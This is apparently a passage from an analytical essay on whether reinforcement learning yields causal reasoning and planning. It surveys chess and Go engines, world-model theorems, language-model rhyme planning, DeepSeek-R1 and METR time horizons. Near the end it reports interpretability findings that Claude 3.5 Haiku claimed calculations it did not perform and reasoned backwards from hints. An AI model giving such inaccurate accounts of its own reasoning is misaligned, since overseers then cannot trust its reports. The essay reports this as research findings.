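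Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in chess, a game with an opponent. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each, they recorded the network's activity on a slightly altered board and copied it, one square at a time, into its processing of the real puzzle. Changing the activity for the square to which Leela would move on its next turn, after the opponent's reply, had a much larger effect than would be expected if the network considered only the current position. It typically reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. A probe could also predict that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

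This comes close to "if I did X then they could do Y, so I'd better do X′", except that the square of the opponent's reply, the Y, was not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles. They had also chosen the puzzles to make look-ahead likely, and don't claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A network can therefore have an internal model of consequences and still choose a move based on its learned priors.

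### Rare situations and the Go programs

One commenter thought it important that the policy networks of Leela and AlphaZero, unlike AlphaStar's, learn from a tree search. This means they learn from games simulated in the search as well as from games they played. Christiano thought this was a difference of degree, perhaps a tenfold speedup, and that a network could get the same benefit by imitating enough people who search in their heads.

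The commenter objected that search teaches a player to handle situations that almost never arise, such as "cheap win" strategies. Serious players never try these on each other because they are easy to defeat, so neither human games nor self-play will contain many examples. Christiano agreed that imitation only prepares a player for the kinds of situations people get into. But he said that AlphaZero's predecessor also trained only on positions from its own games, and that training against somewhat random moves could widen the range.

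Go programs later provided a test of this. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, trains by self-play with tree search and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it against several programs. The opponent itself loses to amateurs, so its wins over KataGo don't reflect general skill at Go.

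The result is awkward for both sides. Christiano's best example of generalisation came from the same family of programs as KataGo, which fails here in a situation that an amateur can handle. But KataGo also explicitly examines its own moves and the replies to them, which orthonormal said AlphaStar couldn't do. If a program with that ability can fail so badly, the lack of it is not enough to explain AlphaStar's failures. KataGo's search relies on a network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network gets rings wrong.

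Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. A new attacker, using a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, still won 81% of games at a lower search setting.
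- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design. Ring attacks beat that too, which left self-play as a likely cause.

The nine rounds resemble the contest between exploiters and main agents in AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues found that the variations between ring attacks look slight to a human, but KataGo could counter each one only after it had appeared in training. This is the strongest evidence for the post's third premise, that such training covers strategies branch by branch. It also makes AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes less surprising.

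### Whether a general agent must contain a model

The post treats having the right policy and having reasoned one's way to it as separate things. For a sufficiently general agent, they may not be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made of up to $n$ steps and achieves each with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its policy alone then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

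$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its action shows which goal has the better chance of success, and enough of these choices give an estimate of an outcome's probability. If the outcome has a 50% chance and the agent is perfect at 51-step goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error rises to about 0.14.

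So a policy that matches a reasoner's across many long goals already contains the predictions that the reasoner would use. This greatly weakens the claim that RL could "only" ever reach the same policy. However, the proof shows only that the agent has this predictive model, not that it uses the model to plan. The proof also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, since they can be optimal without such a model.

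The theorem also doesn't apply to AlphaStar. It assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules stay the same, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but the argument depends on the agent having many goals, and AlphaStar had essentially one, which was to win.

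A model of this kind also falls short of causal knowledge in Pearl's sense. If two things always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other, and not knowing only matters once something in the environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which keeps performing well under a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. This supports orthonormal's assumption that AGI requires causal reasoning, but doesn't show how an agent acquires it. Neither theorem limits what RL can learn or shows how much training it would need.

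## The implications for AGI and the record of language models

Even if reinforcement learning can produce causal reasoning, AGI could be near or far, depending on what else is missing and how much training that would take. The post gave no timeline, and readers drew very different conclusions from it.

### Rival readings in 2019

One commenter rejected the contrast in the post's title. The commenter argued that the real world has an even larger space of situations than StarCraft, so AGI requires a system that works in such a space, and progress on this is progress towards AGI. That seems right, but the real world is also harder in other ways. AlphaStar received a list of units, played under fixed rules, and learned who had won within minutes. It could also play thousands of games at once, while a company or a war can't be run thousands of times in parallel.

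Another commenter accepted the diagnosis and found it alarming, because if genuine causal reasoning is all that's missing, AGI may be a single idea away. They put the chance of AGI at 10% within ten years and about 0.2% for the rest of 2019. Someone else added that 90% of the time needed to reach AGI could have passed with AI still virtually useless compared to humans, if the last insight is what makes the rest useful. So AlphaStar's clumsiness is weak evidence of how long AGI will take.

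The pseudonymous writer Gwern did not think any idea was missing. Gwern's *2019 News* described scaling as the theme of the year, as bigger models, more data and more computing power kept giving better results. Its examples include AlphaStar, MuZero and OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Gwern expected AGI to come from training a very large number of simple units on a wide variety of tasks, without special modules for symbolic reasoning. On this view, a large enough network would learn causal reasoning because it helps.

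AlphaStar is a slightly odd example of this, because adding exploiters to its league, a human design choice, made the agents much stronger with no change to the network. But a third commenter, looking at GPT-2 and the Go programs, had a hunch similar to Gwern's that the remaining advances would be in using computation better in general, not in strategy or decision-making in particular.

### How large, and by copying or by trial and error

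Christiano's two questions make this disagreement easier to test. One was how large a policy built with existing methods would have to be to compete with a human. Christiano guessed between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. AlphaStar had 139 million. Even the low end of the guess is about 7,200 times that, so on Christiano's view AlphaStar's failures at strategy were roughly what to expect from a small network, and not a sign that the method had reached its limit.

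The other question was whether such a policy could learn by copying people instead of by RL. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was a large experiment in copying. It had 175 billion parameters, 116 times as many as GPT-2, and it learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is a form of meta-learning, which orthonormal had agreed might lead an RL agent to reason causally, though it would take too many resources to be practical.

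GPT-3 tended to fall into repetitive loops, and Gwern suspected a known problem with imitation learning. During training the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own. Once it writes a strange sentence, it has to continue from text of a kind that people rarely write, and it has had no practice at recovering. A commenter had suspected the same problem when AlphaStar walled in its own units.

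### orthonormal's change of view

In July 2020 orthonormal published *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, also on LessWrong. For years orthonormal had worried that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might be one or two breakthroughs away. GPT-3 shortened orthonormal's timelines because it suggested that transformative AI might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs". GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design and differ mainly in scale, yet GPT-3 could do things GPT-2 could not. If abilities arrive in stages as a network grows, causal inference and planning might be among the later stages, in which case "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

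Yet in a later review of the AlphaStar post, orthonormal wrote, "I stand by this piece". orthonormal argued that AlphaStar and GPT-3 had both become much better at grouping raw input into useful concepts, but that neither appeared to have anything like a causal model. orthonormal still considered causal reasoning "the thing that puts us in the endgame", but added that even without it, either system could be dangerous if massively scaled up.

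These statements are compatible, because the review is about what GPT-3 could do and the GPT post is about what a much larger successor might learn to do. A person can believe that GPT-3 lacks an ability and also that a larger model will learn it without a change in basic design.

In 2019, orthonormal argued against Christiano that general causal reasoning would need an architectural advance. By July 2020, orthonormal no longer held this view and thought it quite possible that no such advance was necessary. This is a bigger change than the review suggests, because it removes the main reason for treating causal reasoning as a separate obstacle to AGI.

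Other readers mostly took the AlphaStar post as a guide to what GPT-3 lacked. LessWrong's moderators "curated" it in 2020, recommending it to the whole site, partly to compare it with the discussions of GPT-3. According to the curation notice, the same weaknesses applied to GPT and became obvious after a bit of play with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. Another reader routinely asked whether each impressive new system failed the way AlphaStar did. But orthonormal doubted that the post, or any post on the current state of AI, would still be timely a year later.

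### Rhyme as a test of planning

orthonormal's own test for planning was rhyme. A poet who starts the second line of a couplet without a last word in mind may reach the end and find that nothing both rhymes and makes sense. GPT-3 kept painting itself into corners of this kind.

Gwern had a more mundane explanation, that GPT-3 rhymes badly because it processes text as tokens instead of letters. There are about 51,000 tokens, each a numbered word or word fragment, and two words that sound alike may share none. GPT-3 would then have to memorize which words rhyme, almost pair by pair. In support, Gwern found that GPT-3 got better at anagrams when spaces separated the letters, and others found that it got better at arithmetic when commas broke up long numbers. But no formatting change fixed the rhymes, not even phonetic spelling, so the explanation was plausible but unproven. If it was right,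 GPT-3 could have failed orthonormal's test whether or not it could plan.

Nearly five years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhymes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, expecting it to improvise until the last word and then look for one that fitted. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line ending in "starving rabbit". But the internal features that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

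The team then changed these features to test whether they affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, inserting a word made the model end on it 70% of the time. The words in the middle of the line changed too, so the model was writing towards the planned ending.

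So a network that had learned to produce one token at a time had also learned to pick a goal and work back from it, with no search built in. One of the researchers, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explained why predicting text would reward this. A model asked what you call someone who studies the stars has to begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", and it can only get that right if it has already predicted the word "astronomer".

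The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs. A couplet also has no opponent, so when the model chooses "rabbit" first, it is planning its own output and doesn't have to predict how somebody else will react, as "if I did X then they could do Y" requires.

Later work on openly available models shows that rhyme was a poor test of planning in the other direction as well. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if the same internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. They tested Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. On the "a" or "an" problem, the smallest models always chose "a", the middle ones improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model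 got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed mostly by detecting that the line was about to end and retrieving the needed sound from the earlier line. They produced a true rhyme more than half the time. When the researchers changed the target rhyme, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new one in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to it set it up no better than the original words had. Because these models can rhyme tolerably well without planning ahead, a good couplet isn't evidence of planning.

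Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models and found that size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans its rhymes. In all three, a probe on the larger models could identify the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected up to 63% of the endings to the new rhyme. In Llama-3.1-70B, more than twice as large, it did almost nothing, because the model still relied on the last word of the first line. This counts somewhat against a simple picture of developmental stages, in which planning appears once a network reaches a certain size.

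Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason planning is so inconsistent. When a model learns from human text, a bad choice does little harm, because the training data supplies the right word and the model continues from there. A model that has to continue from its own choices, as in reinforcement learning, may be under more pressure to plan.

### Reinforcement learning on top of text prediction

Language models got that kind of training on a large scale in the mid-2020s. A well-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team took a text-prediction model with 671 billion parameters, not far below the low end of Christiano's range, and trained a version called R1-Zero by RL alone, mainly on problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of $G$ solutions, each with its reasoning, and solution $i$ received a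 reward $r_i$. The training then made a solution more or less probable according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one solution in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. R1-Zero's success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

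This is broadly AlphaStar's method of imitation followed by RL, and it works for the same reason. Imitation gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, so RL has successful behavior to reinforce. Christiano had asked whether imitation could replace RL, but in practice the labs used both.

R1 and its successors also write out thoughts of the form "if I did X, then Y" before they answer, which is very close to the post's missing sentence. But the written reasoning may not be what produces the answer. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that when asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint at the answer, it worked backwards to steps that would lead there. In other cases the steps were real. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas,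 the model first represented Texas, and when the researchers replaced that representation with California's, it answered "Sacramento".

### Longer tasks and judgment

By late 2026, models trained in this way could carry out much longer tasks than before. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the horizons of leading models doubled every four months, or eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results for METR with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

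The trend is more certain than any particular horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then be anywhere from 9 to 46 hours. Even so, a long piece of software work is hard to explain as memorized responses, since the agent has to keep dealing with the results of its own earlier choices.

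The models did worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is consistent with how they were trained, because RL needs a reward and nobody has a program that can check whether a research direction was worth taking.

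Choosing a research direction is also closer than most coding to what Orthonormal meant by causal reasoning. A researcher can't try every possible change, so they have to guess what an untried one would do and why. StarCraft also had too many possible strategies to try them all, and AlphaStar relied on human replays to get around this.

### GPT-6 in 2020 and in 2026

OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, so it is tempting to check the remark that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it" against them. The name is nearly all they share with the GPT-6 of the remark. In 2020, a new number meant a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Three more jumps of 116 times would give

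$$1.75\times10^{11} \times 116^3 \approx 2.7\times10^{17}$$

parameters, some 270 times the top of Christiano's range, and no company has trained anything close to that. OpenAI chooses its version numbers as product names, and the training has changed as well, with RL now a large part of it.

Some readers based a forecast on the remark. *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, a question on LessWrong, put the chance of transformative AI before 2025 at 90%, provided that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might indeed be enough and that a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would arrive within months. No such model arrived, so the forecast was never properly tested. Orthonormal's own claim was weaker, because it was worded with "might" and had no date.

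AI has not yet changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but language models have improved a lot since GPT-3 without the new architecture that orthonormal expected in 2019. R1-Zero is a transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3, and it was trained by trial and error with a reward, a method AlphaStar also used. Whether "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" has been right so far depends on whether combining transformers with this training method at this scale counts as a breakthrough.
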